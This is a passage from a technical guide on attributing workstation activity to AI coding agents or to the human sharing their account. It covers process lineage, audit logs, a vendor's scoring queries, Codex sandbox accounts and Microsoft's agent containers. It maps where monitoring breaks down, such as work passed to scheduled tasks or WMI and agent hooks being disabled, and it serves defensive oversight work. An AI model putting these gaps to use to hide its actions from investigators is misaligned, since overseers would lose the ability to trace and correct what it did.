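Older guides to macOS recommend OpenBSM, an audit system with its own auditd. Apple's manual page, *AUDITD(8)*, states that the system has been deprecated since macOS 11 and disabled since macOS 14, and that a future version will remove it. An administrator can turn it back on by copying `/etc/security/audit_control.example` to `/etc/security/audit_control`, running `launchctl enable system/com.apple.auditd` and restarting the Mac. According to STIG Viewer, the Defense Department's guide for macOS 26 still required OpenBSM in February 2026, so that version still included it. Administrators should confirm that it exists on macOS 27 before they rely on it there.

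macOS includes both OpenBSM and eslogger, although Tenable's *3.1 Ensure Security Auditing Is Enabled*, a CIS benchmark item, describes OpenBSM as the only logging of this kind in macOS. The advice to enable OpenBSM still makes some sense for a company without a security product, as long as Apple keeps it, because unlike eslogger, it was built to run permanently.

The macOS unified log is always on. It collects messages that macOS and applications write to it, but doesn't routinely include the command lines of new processes. An investigator might find signs that an app was running, but is unlikely to find a command such as `bash ./test-and-post.sh`. macOS also hides some values in the log for privacy.

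Entries in the macOS unified log may be deleted before anyone looks at them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Inside the Unified Log 3* (2025) reports that the log once covered up to 20 days, but that a Mac left awake may now keep only the last 20 hours of stored entries, or less. Administrators can't set the size limit, and custom logging profiles extend the period only a little. The eslogger tool can write its events to the unified log, but they would share the limited space with all other entries, and events over 32 KB would be truncated. It is safer to store eslogger's events in a separate file or send them to a central service.

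### The responsible process

macOS assigns each process a responsible process, usually the app on whose behalf it runs. The system uses it to decide whose permissions apply, which is why eslogger in Terminal depends on Terminal's Full Disk Access. Endpoint Security includes it in process events alongside the parent.

The responsible process helps identify an agent that runs as its own app. If the app starts a helper, and the helper starts Bash and then exits, macOS makes the system process launchd the new parent of Bash. The parent then no longer leads to the agent, but the responsible process can still be the agent's app.

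The field is much less useful for an agent that runs in a terminal. In the constructed example, Terminal is the responsible process for agent, for the Bash process that agent starts, and for every command that Alice types in another Terminal window. An editor such as Cursor can be the responsible process for both its agent's commands and the user's. In both cases the parent process, such as agent (6700) in the example, is better evidence if the agent has its own process. The field can also give the child process itself, either because a program started it as responsible for itself or because the responsible process has exited.

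### Network connections on macOS

Process events would show that Bash started curl, and curl's arguments might include the address, but the events wouldn't show whether curl connected to it. Endpoint Security doesn't report ordinary internet connections, and its socket events cover only connections between programs on the same Mac.

Apple provides a separate framework, Network Extension, for software that monitors or filters traffic. For each new connection, a content filter built on it receives the destination, a token for the process that opened the connection, and sometimes the site's name. The investigator can match that token with the exec event for curl and follow the parent processes back to the agent. macOS doesn't come with a content filter that keeps a history of these connections, so the employer needs a security product or a firewall such as Little Snitch. A product that records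 Endpoint Security events doesn't necessarily record connections too.

OpenBSM can record some network calls if an administrator has re-enabled it. A developer in Apple's forum thread *BSM audit can't work in macOS 14 Sonoma beta* had used it to find programs that listen for incoming connections. Apple intends to remove OpenBSM, so Network Extension is the safer choice for new monitoring.

| | Linux | macOS |
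|---|---|---|
| Command lines | auditd with an execve rule, Sysmon for Linux or another eBPF tool | Endpoint Security, with eslogger or a security product to save the events |
| Script text | None for Bash or Python, apart from code in the command line; PowerShell 7 can log its own | None for Bash, zsh or Python, apart from code in the command line; PowerShell 7 can log its own |
| Connections | auditd with a connect rule, Sysmon for Linux or another eBPF tool | A content filter built on Network Extension |
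| Default state | auditd runs on RHEL but needs rules for launches and connections; Debian and Ubuntu generally omit it | Endpoint Security is available but macOS saves none of its events; OpenBSM is off; the unified log is on but rarely contains command lines |

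## Tracing activity to an agent that runs under the user's account

An investigator can trace pwsh.exe back to agent.exe, but that helps only if she knows that agent.exe is an AI agent. Attribution under a shared account therefore starts with an inventory of the agent programs on the machine. She can then look for evidence that connects an action to one of them. The strongest evidence identifies the agent's program or the processes it started. Evidence that the agent was using the same files at about the same time is the weakest, because the person working with it usually was too.

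### Which agents are on the machine

Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for managing an organisation's AI agents, lists the agents it finds on Windows workstations. At its launch on 1 May 2026, it covered only OpenClaw, and Microsoft (2026) promised to add others soon. In late November, *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents in Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) listed 23 programs, not the 40 in its headline, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Agent 365 could detect all 23 but block only seven. The feature was still a preview that organisations had to opt into, and covered only Windows machines enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

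Agent 365 combines information from Intune, Microsoft Defender and Microsoft's identity service, according to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026). Intune's own list of applications is a poor substitute because it contains only programs registered as ordinary Windows or Store apps. It misses many coding agents, which developers often install as editor extensions or through npm, a package manager for JavaScript.

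Defender's inventory is more useful to an investigator. According to Microsoft, each entry lists the agent's name, version and related process, the user and device, and when Defender first detected the agent. The investigator needs the process name to search for event 4688. The entry also shows whether the agent acts without asking for approval, though Alice may have changed that setting since the incident. Defender creates one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent. If Alice runs Claude Code in 15 project folders, Microsoft counts one agent, so the inventory can't show which project or conversation an action came from.

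One of Microsoft's ready-made Defender queries matches agents to users by finding everyone with credentials on the device, which could mislead an investigator. If a colleague of Alice's can also sign in to WS-042, the results will connect him to her agent even if he has never opened it. The user named in the inventory entry is better evidence.

An empty inventory doesn't prove that a machine has no agents. Defender's discovery works only if Defender Antivirus is in active mode, so a company that relies on another vendor's antivirus may see nothing. In the May version of Agent 365, the list of devices stayed blank until an administrator turned on detection. It's also unclear whether discovery covers Macs. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced discovery of more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's documentation for the same preview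 mentions only Windows.

For a mixed fleet, osquery, a tool for querying the state of computers, has wider coverage. Elastic's *Osquery Manager integration* includes ready-made queries for Windows, macOS and Linux that look for running agents and MCP servers, installed AI packages and extensions, configuration files, and programs set to start automatically. Because the queries cover packages and extensions as well as applications, they can find agents that Intune's list omits.

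The osquery queries for installed software return a full list each time, but those for running processes report only changes since the previous run. If Alice starts agent.exe at 08:50 and leaves it open, it appears once, and a search of the hour around an incident at 14:00 won't find it. A process that starts and ends between two runs never appears.

Neither company's inventory will reliably find an agent that an employee wrote, such as a short Python script that sends requests to a model and runs the replies. Network records can help, because a python.exe process that repeatedly contacts a model's provider is worth investigating.

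### The agent's own program

An action by the agent's own process is the easiest to attribute. If agent.exe itself edited a file, and agent.exe really is the agent, the investigator knows which program acted. Since anyone can rename a program, she should check the executable itself as well as its name.

A valid digital signature shows who published the program, because the publisher creates it with a private key and any later change to the file invalidates it. *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026), Security Risk Advisors' (SRA's) technical companion to its post, instead looks for "Anthropic" as the company name in the program's version information. That is quick to search but weaker evidence, because any developer can write that name into a file.

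Some agents have no signed program of their own. An agent written in JavaScript, for example, may run inside node.exe, whose signature identifies the publisher of Node.js. The investigator then has to rely on the command line, which normally includes the path of the agent's code. If that path is in Alice's folders, she or any program running under her account could have altered the code, so a familiar path is weaker evidence than a signature.

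### Process lineage

Most of an agent's commands run in other programs, which analysts can trace to the agent through their parent processes. HawkinsOperations' *When AI tooling looks like a LOLBin*, an undated account of a search through one set of event 4688 records, gives an example. The analyst found an unfamiliar program repeatedly starting pwsh.exe, which often indicates an attack. That program's full path led to an npm folder containing codex.exe, OpenAI's coding agent.

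That account reports 1,840 PowerShell starts but only 220 events in total, so its counts don't agree. It is still useful evidence of how Codex's processes relate to each other. In one chain it lists, a helper program, codex-command-runner, started pwsh.exe. A search for direct children of codex.exe would miss those shells, so an investigator should follow the chain through several generations.

The HawkinsOperations analyst then filtered Codex's processes out of the view by their path. The folder belongs to the user, so malware running under the user's account could put a program there, and the analyst was too confident in arguing that a malicious program would not match the path. If a company applies the filter when it collects events, it also loses the agent's records, as it would with a Sysmon exclusion.

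Lineage can also point to the agent when a person acted. Claude Code lets users run a shell command directly by typing an exclamation mark before it, and the new process still descends from the agent. Similarly, if an agent opens a terminal or editor window that Alice then uses, everything she starts from that window has the agent among its ancestors. Lineage shows which program started a process, but it is weaker evidence of who used the process later.

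### Arguments, sessions, timing and files

Command-line arguments can connect a process to an agent when the program's name is too general to do so. SRA searches for text specific to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, such as `mcp__cowork__`, the prefix of its tool names. Some arguments also show what the agent could do. For example, an argument that bypasses permission checks suggests that nobody approved the individual actions. However, a person can also type any of these arguments. Vendors change them too, so SRA recommends checking the list of arguments against new records every quarter.

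Environment variables, the named settings that a process inherits from its parent, can serve the same purpose. Elastic uses them to distinguish Cursor's editor from its command-line version. The editor is based on Visual Studio Code and passes on variables such as `VSCODE_PID`, while the command-line version sets none of these. Neither event 4688 nor Sysmon event 1 includes environment variables, so a Windows investigator usually needs another source for them.

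A shared logon session is much weaker evidence, because Alice's own programs have the same logon ID as the agent's. It is more useful for ruling the agent out, since the agent probably didn't directly perform an action that came from a session in which no agent was running. SRA's queries use Defender's SessionId instead of the logon ID. SessionId is the number Windows gives to a desktop session, and session 0 is for services.

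When an agent is always busy, an event's closeness in time to the agent's activity adds little evidence that the agent caused it. Elastic's count of its own developers' tool calls comes to roughly 200 events per machine per day. With an agent that active, almost anything Alice did during a working session would fall within a few minutes of one of the agent's actions.

Shared files are the least reliable sign that activity came from the agent. Alice opened the agent in a project she was working on, so she is likely to open the same files herself. Agents also read far more than they change. Elastic recorded about four file reads for every shell command, so an agent soon reads a large part of a project, and a match with one of those files is weak evidence.

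Elastic's osquery integration includes queries that look for AI processes alongside files that hold passwords or keys. On macOS and Linux, a result means that the process had the file open. On Windows, it means only that the user had both an AI process and such a file, so it doesn't show that the agent read the file.

### Where process lineage breaks

Windows records the program that started a process as that process's parent, even if the program did so at another program's request. An agent can therefore cause an action that has no visible connection to the agent.

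Suppose the constructed agent creates a scheduled task at 09:20 to run test-and-post.ps1 again at 18:00. At 18:00 the Task Scheduler service starts PowerShell, and event 4688 lists svchost.exe, the program that hosts the service, as the creator. Alice may have closed agent.exe hours earlier. To connect the 18:00 run to the agent, the investigator has to look for evidence of how the task was created. If the agent used schtasks.exe, that program has its own process record, with the agent among its ancestors. PowerShell can also create a task without starting another program. The evidence is then in event 4104 or, if administrators have turned on the relevant auditing, in event 4698, which records new scheduled tasks.

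Windows services cause the same difficulty without the delay. A program can use Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) to start another program, and the new process has a WMI service process as its parent. Administrators' scripts routinely start programs this way, and a script that an agent writes may do the same.

An application that is already open may also take over the work. If Alice's browser is running and the agent issues a command to open a web page, a new browser process usually passes the address to the existing one and exits. The existing process, which Alice started from the desktop, then makes the connection. Only the short-lived process descends from the agent, and an investigator who starts from the connection will not find it. Word and code editors can hand over files in a similar way. If the agent controls the screen, there may be no short-lived process at all.

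| How the agent passes on the work | Parent in the process record | Where the agent may still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | svchost.exe | Process record for schtasks.exe; event 4104 or 4698 |
| Request through WMI | wmiprvse.exe | Event 4104, or the command line of the program that made the request |
| Page or file opened in a running application | The application's original parent, often explorer.exe | Process record for the short-lived second copy |

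A code editor causes a different problem, because the lineage is complete but leads to a program that both Alice and the agent use. Suppose she works in editor.exe, which has a terminal panel and a built-in agent. She types `git push` in the panel, and a minute later the agent runs `git push` too. Both git.exe processes have a shell as their parent, and both shells descend from editor.exe.

Small differences may still separate Alice's commands from the agent's. Her terminal is probably one long-running shell, while an agent may start a new shell for each command, with options such as `-NoProfile`. Editors based on Visual Studio Code also tend to run terminals and extensions in separate helper processes. These share a program name but have different process IDs, so an investigator who knows which process is which can sometimes tell an extension's shell from the user's. But some agents run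 commands in the editor's own terminal, where Alice can also type. These differences then disappear, and only a record from the agent itself, such as a log written by a hook, can separate her commands from the agent's.

### SRA's scoring model

SRA addresses these gaps by combining several signs. In May 2026, it published six queries for Microsoft Defender that score file, process and network events by how likely they are to be the work of Claude Cowork. The queries first find processes that are almost certainly Cowork, which SRA calls seeds. They then give other events points for their connections to a seed.

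| Tier | Evidence | Points for each sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cowork's program name, company name, folder or arguments | 10 to 35 |
| 2 | Process lineage: the seed itself, its child, grandchild or great-grandchild | 40, 25, 15 or 8 |
| 3 | Time since a seed: within 5, 15 or 45 minutes | 20, 12 or 5 |
| 4 | Same file within 30 minutes, same user and session, a folder Cowork was given, or file and network activity by one process | 15 to 25 |
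| 5 | Connections to an AI vendor, or connections that fit the file activity | 10 to 35 |
| 6 | Indirect signs, such as activity by a virtual machine | 10 or 20 |
| 7 | PowerShell options and commands that attackers often use, in a process that descends from Cowork | 10 to 30 |

The queries also subtract points for activity that is probably routine. An event loses 60 points if the program behind it is on a list of noisy processes, which includes svchost.exe and onedrive.exe, and 50 if it belongs to session 0. Connections to common telemetry sites lose 20 points, and two minor types of event lose 15, unless there are other signs of AI activity. The result, limited to a range of 0 to 100, determines the class.

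| Class | Published range | SRA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI, local | 90–100 | Raise an alert or label automatically |
| Direct AI, network | 80–100 | Raise an alert or label automatically |
| AI-mediated | 50–79 | Use in investigations, without an automatic alert |
| Weak / review | 30–49 | Keep in a queue and use for tuning |
| Background | Below 30 | Suppress |

SRA's published classification code does not quite match these ranges. It tests for a score of 90 first, so a network event with 95 points becomes "Direct AI, local". An event with 85 points and no network sign becomes "AI-mediated", although the published range for that class ends at 79. Anyone who reports a class from these queries should report the score with it.

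The weights produce some awkward results. The cases below are calculated from SRA's published points, not taken from the output of its queries, and assume that no other signs apply.

Suppose first that Cowork starts PowerShell, and PowerShell starts a test program three minutes later. As Cowork's grandchild, the test program gets 15 points for lineage. It gets another 20 for starting within five minutes of the seed and 15 for the shared session. The total of 50 is just enough to classify it as "AI-mediated".

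In the second case, Cowork reads a spreadsheet, and three minutes later Alice opens it herself from the desktop. Her action gets 25 points for the shared file, 20 for the time and 15 for the session. Her total of 60 is also classed as "AI-mediated" and is higher than the agent's score.

The result follows from the weights, which reverse the usual ranking of the evidence. A grandchild process gets 15 points for its lineage, while any event by the same user can get 20 for happening within five minutes. A matching file is worth 25 points, the same as being the agent's direct child.

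SRA acknowledges that when a person opens a file Cowork has read, the action can be classed as "AI-mediated". It regards this as an honest reflection of uncertainty, and says it kept the weights for indirect signs low so that coincidences would not count as direct AI activity. But those weights may still be too high. If Alice's spreadsheet were in a folder that Cowork had permission to use, her score would rise to 75. If Excel then contacted a server, the score would gain 20 points for file and network activity by one process, reaching 95. A query that counted all five signs together would class her own action as "Direct AI, local".

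The name "AI-mediated" adds to the risk. SRA suggests that investigators describe this class as "the user appears to have used Cowork to do X." That statement would be false in the second case. "The action occurred near Cowork activity" would be accurate in both cases and safer for a staff investigation.

A long delay after the latest seed can also lower the score of an action with unbroken lineage. If the grandchild process starts 20 minutes after that seed, as it might in a long series of tests, its total falls to 35, which is rated "Weak / review". A great-grandchild that starts an hour after the seed gets 23 points, and the queries suppress it as background.

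Scheduled tasks score lower. Suppose Cowork creates a task that runs three minutes later in session 0. The launch gets 20 points for the time but loses 60 because svchost.exe started the process and another 50 for the session. The total is −90, which becomes 0. SRA made these deductions large because testing without them produced too many false positives, and svchost.exe starts many processes unrelated to an agent. As a result, the model will probably miss work that Cowork hands to a service, so an investigator should search for new tasks separately.

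SRA's posts don't include measurements of how often the queries label people's actions as AI or miss agents' actions. The points are SRA's judgement of how much each sign should count, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the agent acted. They also apply only to Cowork, and a company that uses another agent would need its own list of program names, arguments and vendor addresses.

According to SRA, matching by time can be unreliable when several agent sessions run on one machine, so the queries should then match on the seed's unique process identifier. If Defender hasn't supplied that identifier, SRA recommends combining the process ID with the process's creation time.

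A company could measure the error rate itself. On a few test machines, a person and an agent would each perform a known list of tasks on the same files, and testers would record who did what. They would then compare those records with the scores to find how often each class was wrong. The tests should include scheduled tasks, long jobs and a shared editor, since simple commands alone would make the scores look more accurate than they are.

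### Elastic and SRA on what endpoint records can show

Elastic claims that EDR software cannot tell an agent from a developer. SRA's position is closer to this than it sounds, because SRA claims to attribute activity only with a stated level of confidence and concedes that Defender cannot always prove whether a person or an AI acted.

Elastic and SRA disagree partly because they chose different agents as examples. Elastic uses Cursor, where the agent and the user's terminal can share a parent process, while SRA uses Cowork, which has its own program and distinctive command-line arguments.

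SRA and Elastic disagree mainly about which record to trust. SRA prefers EDR because it is independent of the agent and most companies already have it. Elastic prefers to record each tool call through the agent's hooks, which gives the exact command without scoring, though it admits that a developer with administrator rights can remove them. The two kinds of record fail in different circumstances, so it helps to have both. If a hook logged a command at 09:14:06 and the process record shows agent.exe starting it a second later, the investigator doesn't need a score. She should check whether someone disabled the hook if the process record shows a command from agent.exe that no hook logged.

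EDR products have also begun to distinguish agents from ordinary processes. According to Shteinberg, Defender has been able to block malicious activity by Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI since June 2026, and the alert includes the agent's session as well as the process tree. EDR previously lacked this link between activity and an agent's session, but Defender provides it only for activity it classifies as malicious. An ordinary command that sends the wrong file to reports.example.com may not trigger an alert.

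The security company CrowdStrike already counts possible threats triggered by agents separately from those triggered by people, and reports that agents trigger them at 2.5 times the rate people do. Some EDR vendors evidently consider the distinction reliable enough for statistics. A disciplinary case needs stronger evidence, because misattributing one command can put the blame on the wrong person even if it hardly changes the total.

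## Giving the agent an account of its own

Investigators have to rely on lineage, timing and scores only because Alice and her agent share an account. If the agent's commands run under a separate account, they have a different SID, and investigators can distinguish them from Alice's without inference in any log that records the account. On Windows, these logs include event 4688, PowerShell's event 4104 and Sysmon's process and connection records. A separate account doesn't make event 5156 more useful, because that event doesn't record the local user.

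A separate account also helps when process lineage doesn't link a process to the agent. For example, a process that the agent starts through WMI doesn't have the agent as its parent, but it normally runs under the account that made the request. Alice's actions are also easier to recognise, because if she opens a spreadsheet that the agent read three minutes earlier, the record shows CONTOSO\alice.

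### Codex's sandbox accounts

OpenAI's Codex can already run its commands under a separate account on Windows. In its preferred `elevated` mode, a setup program creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from the first but not the second.

OpenAI added the accounts to control network access, and clearer logs are a side effect. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows Firewall could not target only the agent's commands while they ran as the user. A rule for codex.exe would not cover the Git and Python processes that Codex starts, and a rule for python.exe would also block the user's own scripts.

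Codex now starts a command in three steps:

1. codex.exe, which runs as Alice, calls CreateProcessWithLogonW with a sandbox account's name and password. Windows opens a new logon session and starts a small program, codex-command-runner.exe, in it.
2. The runner makes a restricted copy of its own access token, which limits where the command can write files.
3. The runner calls CreateProcessAsUserW to start the command with the restricted token.

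Codex needs the runner because of a Windows privilege rule. OpenAI first tried to have codex.exe do everything, but it couldn't reliably start a process with another account's restricted token.

Suppose the agent in the constructed example were Codex, with process 6700 running codex.exe instead of agent.exe. The first step should produce event 4648, which records that a program used an explicit name and password, and event 4624, which records a successful sign-in. Wiesen describes the Windows calls but not the log entries, so the table shows what Windows normally logs for those calls. A company should check these entries on a test machine before relying on them.

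| Time (UTC) | Event | Main values in the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52:30 | 4688, start of codex.exe (0x1a2c) | Creator Subject: CONTOSO\alice, 0x5f3a1 |
| 09:14:06 | 4648, use of explicit credentials | Subject: CONTOSO\alice, 0x5f3a1; credentials of WS-042\CodexSandboxOnline |
| 09:14:06 | 4624, successful sign-in | Subject: CONTOSO\alice, 0x5f3a1; New Logon: WS-042\CodexSandboxOnline, 0x9b4e72 |
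| 09:14:06 | 4688, start of codex-command-runner.exe (0x2034) | Target Subject: WS-042\CodexSandboxOnline, 0x9b4e72 |
| 09:14:07 | 4688, start of pwsh.exe (0x2f10) | Creator Subject: WS-042\CodexSandboxOnline, 0x9b4e72; creator process: 0x2034 |

The second step adds no sign-in event because the restricted token belongs to the runner's existing session. PowerShell therefore has the same logon ID as the runner.

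To trace pwsh.exe back to Alice, an investigator can follow the logon IDs:

1. Read SubjectLogonId in the 4688 entry for pwsh.exe. It is 0x9b4e72.
2. Find the 4624 entry on WS-042 whose TargetLogonId is 0x9b4e72, looking only at the period since the computer last started. Its Subject is CONTOSO\alice, with logon ID 0x5f3a1.
3. Find the 4624 entry whose TargetLogonId is 0x5f3a1. This is Alice's own sign-in that morning.

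Event 4648 supports the second step but can't replace it, because it contains Alice's logon ID, not the new one. Both sign-in events may also list svchost.exe as the process, because CreateProcessWithLogonW passes its work to the Windows Secondary Logon service. For the same reason, the Creator Subject in the runner's 4688 entry may be the computer's own account, so the field to search is Target Subject.

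Windows workstations record successful sign-ins by default, but not process starts (event 4688). Even if nobody has turned on event 4688, the Security log should show that a program in Alice's session signed in to CodexSandboxOnline at 09:14, though it would not show what ran afterwards.

Wiesen says the runner's only job is to start the requested command, so Codex probably starts a new runner and opens a new logon session for each command. An analyst could then use one logon ID to collect a command and everything it started. However, each command would add at least two sign-in entries to the Security log, including events 4624 and 4648. The 4624 entry should have logon type 2, which Windows also uses when a person signs in at the keyboard, so a report that counts type 2 sign-ins would greatly overstate how often people signed in. Intruders using stolen passwords also produce event 4648,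 so security staff may need to adjust their alerts.

The account name also shows whether the command could use the network. PowerShell must run as CodexSandboxOnline to post the constructed test result. If it had run as CodexSandboxOffline, the firewall should have blocked the connection, and Windows could have recorded event 5157.

Both accounts are local, so their SIDs differ from machine to machine. A search across the company should use the account names instead. Anyone with administrator rights could create an account with the same name, but event 4720, which records new accounts, can show who created it and when.

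### When Codex runs commands as the user

Codex's `unelevated` mode restricts commands without changing the account they run under. Codex creates a SID called sandbox-write, which belongs to no user, and gives it permission to change the project folder. It then starts each command with a restricted token derived from Alice's. A write can succeed only if both Alice and at least one SID on the token's restricted list have permission. The list contains sandbox-write, Alice's logon session and Everyone.

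Event 4688 records the token's user but not the SIDs on its restricted list. The entry for pwsh.exe would therefore show CONTOSO\alice and logon ID 0x5f3a1, and the command would produce no 4648 or 4624 entry. An investigator would have to rely on process lineage, as with any agent that shares the user's account.

The unelevated mode's network controls may leave a small trace. Codex sets environment variables that direct web traffic to a proxy at 127.0.0.1, port 9, where nothing answers. If Windows records event 5156, an attempt by pwsh.exe to reach that address suggests that Codex started pwsh.exe, since Alice's own terminal would not normally have those settings. A program that ignores the variables leaves no such trace. It also isn't blocked, which is why OpenAI came to regard this protection as too weak.

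OpenAI says Codex can switch to unelevated mode when it cannot finish the elevated setup, so the configuration file doesn't prove which mode was in use. The sign-in events and the presence of codex-command-runner.exe under a sandbox account are better evidence. Codex also has a full access mode, which removes the restrictions, so commands run in that mode probably appear under Alice's account.

On macOS and Linux, Codex uses sandboxes built on tools such as Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which restrict a process without giving it a separate account in the logs. A Linux administrator could instead create an account for the agent and have Alice use sudo to run the agent under it. The audit record would then contain the agent's account as `uid` and Alice's as `auid`, so a single entry would identify both.

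### Setup rights and file permissions

An administrator has to approve the elevated setup. An employer's policies may prevent the setup program from creating accounts or firewall rules. The policies may also deny the new accounts the type of sign-in the runner needs, in which case commands fail with Windows error 1385. If Windows audits failed sign-ins, event 4625 should record the refusal. With two local accounts per machine, 1,000 workstations would have 2,000 extra accounts, which auditors may ask about.

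The sandbox accounts need file permissions that Windows doesn't give them by default. One user normally can't read another's profile folder, so the setup grants the sandbox accounts read access to Alice's profile and several system folders. Wiesen describes this as a best-effort process that runs in the background because it can be slow. A command may still fail to read a folder that Alice can open. If so, she can add the folder for the current session with `/sandbox-add-read-dir`.

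OpenAI wants the sandbox to be able to read roughly what Alice can read, so giving the agent a separate account doesn't rule it out as the source of a leak from her documents. The sandbox limits writing more tightly than reading, but the agent can still write to any folder that Everyone can change, because Everyone is on the token's restricted list. Codex warns users about such folders.

Separate accounts can also leave evidence in files. A new file on Windows normally belongs to the account that created it, so if the agent's command writes a test report, the file's owner should be CodexSandboxOnline, even on a machine that doesn't log process starts. Editing an existing file doesn't change its owner.

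### Microsoft's agent accounts and agent workspace

OpenAI had to build its own sandbox from several Windows features, but Microsoft is adding separate accounts for agents to Windows itself. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts, which are standard accounts without administrator rights, and the agent workspace, where an agent can use its own desktop while the user works on another. The first agent to use them was Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in applications on the user's behalf.

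Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that each agent has its own account and that the workspace runs in a separate Windows session. A process in the workspace should therefore have a different SID and a different logon ID from Alice's programs. When an agent clicks in an application that the user already had open, process lineage can't show that the agent did it. The workspace would solve this problem because the agent opens its own copy of the application there, under its own account.

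As of December 2025, the feature was a preview for Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. It is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the machine. Agents can then request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. Newer preview builds prompt the user for consent and allow separate permissions for each agent.

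MCP servers can also run in the workspace. According to Microsoft, a server contained this way runs in a separate session under an agent account, but it must be an .exe file with a Windows package identity. A server that a developer runs as a Python or Node.js script doesn't meet this requirement, so its activity would probably still appear under the developer's account.

Microsoft's design principles go further than the features it has documented. One principle is that an agent's actions should be distinguishable from a user's. Another is that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities and that Windows should be able to verify those actions with "a tamper-evident audit log". Later changes to an entry in such a log would be detectable. Microsoft presents the log as a goal and gives no event numbers, location or instructions for it, so an employer can't yet plan an investigation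 around it.

The preview had side effects that could confuse an investigator. On enterprise machines, Intune could leave behind profiles for agent accounts in `C:\Users`, typically with names ending in `_$`. If an agent was still using the PC when Alice went to shut it down, Windows could also warn her that someone else was using it.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system that lets developers specify which files and network sites an agent may use. The operating system enforces these limits. MXC offers several kinds of isolation, not all of which give the agent a separate account. InfoQ (2026) describes process isolation as a way to contain an agent, and session isolation as the choice for agents that need their own desktops and identities.

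Session isolation is the kind that helps with attribution. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) states that these sessions run under distinct user accounts and that Windows attributes all activity in the container to either a local identity or one backed by Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service. With a local account, an investigator should see the same kind of separation that Codex's sandbox accounts provide. An Entra identity could also let the investigator follow one agent across several machines and cloud services.

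Process isolation probably leaves Alice's name in the logs. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* describes it as running the agent within the same user session. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that process isolation on Windows uses mechanisms based on AppContainer, the sandbox built for Windows apps. An AppContainer process keeps the user's SID and adds an identifier for the container, but event 4688 has no field for that identifier. The entry should therefore show CONTOSO\alice and 0x5f3a1.

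The Mandatory Label may still differ between the agent's processes and Alice's. AppContainer processes normally run at low integrity, which event 4688 records as S-1-16-4096, whereas Alice's ordinary programs run at medium integrity. A low-integrity label is only supporting evidence of agent activity, because web browsers and Store apps also start low-integrity processes.

GitHub's Copilot CLI has adopted process isolation, so its commands probably still appear under the user's account. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that Codex supports MXC too, but doesn't specify the kind of container. If OpenAI replaced the sandbox accounts with process containers, the agent might be just as well contained, but its commands would again appear under Alice's account. Administrators should check the account in event 4688 after such an update.

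MXC can list operations that the agent's policy forbids in a JSON report. Its learning mode blocks these operations, while its permissive mode allows them. According to Clubic, MXC produces these reports only for process containers on Windows. The reports are meant for adjusting permissions and cover only operations outside the policy, so they are not a complete history of what the agent did.

MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. During the preview, Microsoft warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary, and session isolation was experimental and required an Insider build of Windows. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October announcement, still says Entra's part in separating agent activity from user activity is coming "soon". Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also lists the identity controls among the features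 left for later.

*Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) reports that by mid-November Microsoft had a preview of Intune controls for local agents. The controls can mark a device with an unapproved agent as noncompliant and block the device from company data. They help an employer control which agents run, but they don't establish which agent carried out an action.

### Windows 365 for Agents

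Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since June 2026, gives the agent a separate computer as well as a separate account. The agent works on a Cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres that the employer manages through Intune. Alice's workstation would hold no process record of the agent's commands, because they run on the Cloud PC.

Microsoft states that each agent uses a dedicated Entra account and that the identity belongs to the session, not the device. The computer's name alone may not identify the agent, so an investigator should search for the account and the session as well as the machine. She should also make sure that the Cloud PC sends its logs elsewhere, because Microsoft describes it as disposable.

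This service comes closest to connecting an action with the request behind it. According to Microsoft, its audit view combines the user's original prompt and the agent's task, both taken from Agent 365, with Entra sign-in records for the person and the agent. None of the local accounts described above does that by itself. But the agent has to work on the Cloud PC, so the service doesn't cover a coding agent that Alice runs in a project on WS-042.

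| Arrangement | Release status | Account the logs should show for the agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, elevated sandbox | Available, preferred mode | CodexSandboxOffline or CodexSandboxOnline |
| Codex, unelevated sandbox | Available, fallback mode | The user's |
| Windows agent workspace | Insider preview as of December 2025 | A separate agent account |
| MXC process isolation | Generally available since October 2026 | Probably the user's |
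| MXC session isolation | Generally available since October 2026 | A separate Windows account; separation through Entra still to come |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available since June 2026 | A dedicated Entra account |

### What a separate account leaves open

The harness may still act as the user. Even in elevated mode, codex.exe runs under Alice's account, so its connections to the model's provider appear under her name, as does anything else it does itself instead of passing to the runner. An investigator would miss this activity by searching only for the sandbox accounts, or wrongly attribute it to Alice by assuming that she did everything recorded under CONTOSO\alice.

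One account can also serve several agent sessions. The Codex app can run agent threads in parallel, but Codex creates only two sandbox accounts. If two threads each run a command at 09:14, both log entries may show the account CodexSandboxOnline. Different logon IDs would distinguish the commands but wouldn't show which thread ran each one.

Alice might be able to use the sandbox account herself. Codex stores the account's password in encrypted form where the sandbox accounts can't read it, but codex.exe has to obtain the password while running as Alice. Another program under her account could probably do the same. She could then run a command as CodexSandboxOnline and blame the agent. Malware that had infected her account could also run commands this way. The new process would probably not descend from codex.exe, so lineage is still worth checking.

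The sign-in events can mislead an investigator too. In the constructed example, codex.exe supplied a password that Alice may never have seen. But events 4648 and 4624 both give her as the Subject, so she may appear to have typed the password and deliberately started a program under another account. The entries also don't show whether she asked for the post to reports.example.com.

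## Records kept by the agent itself

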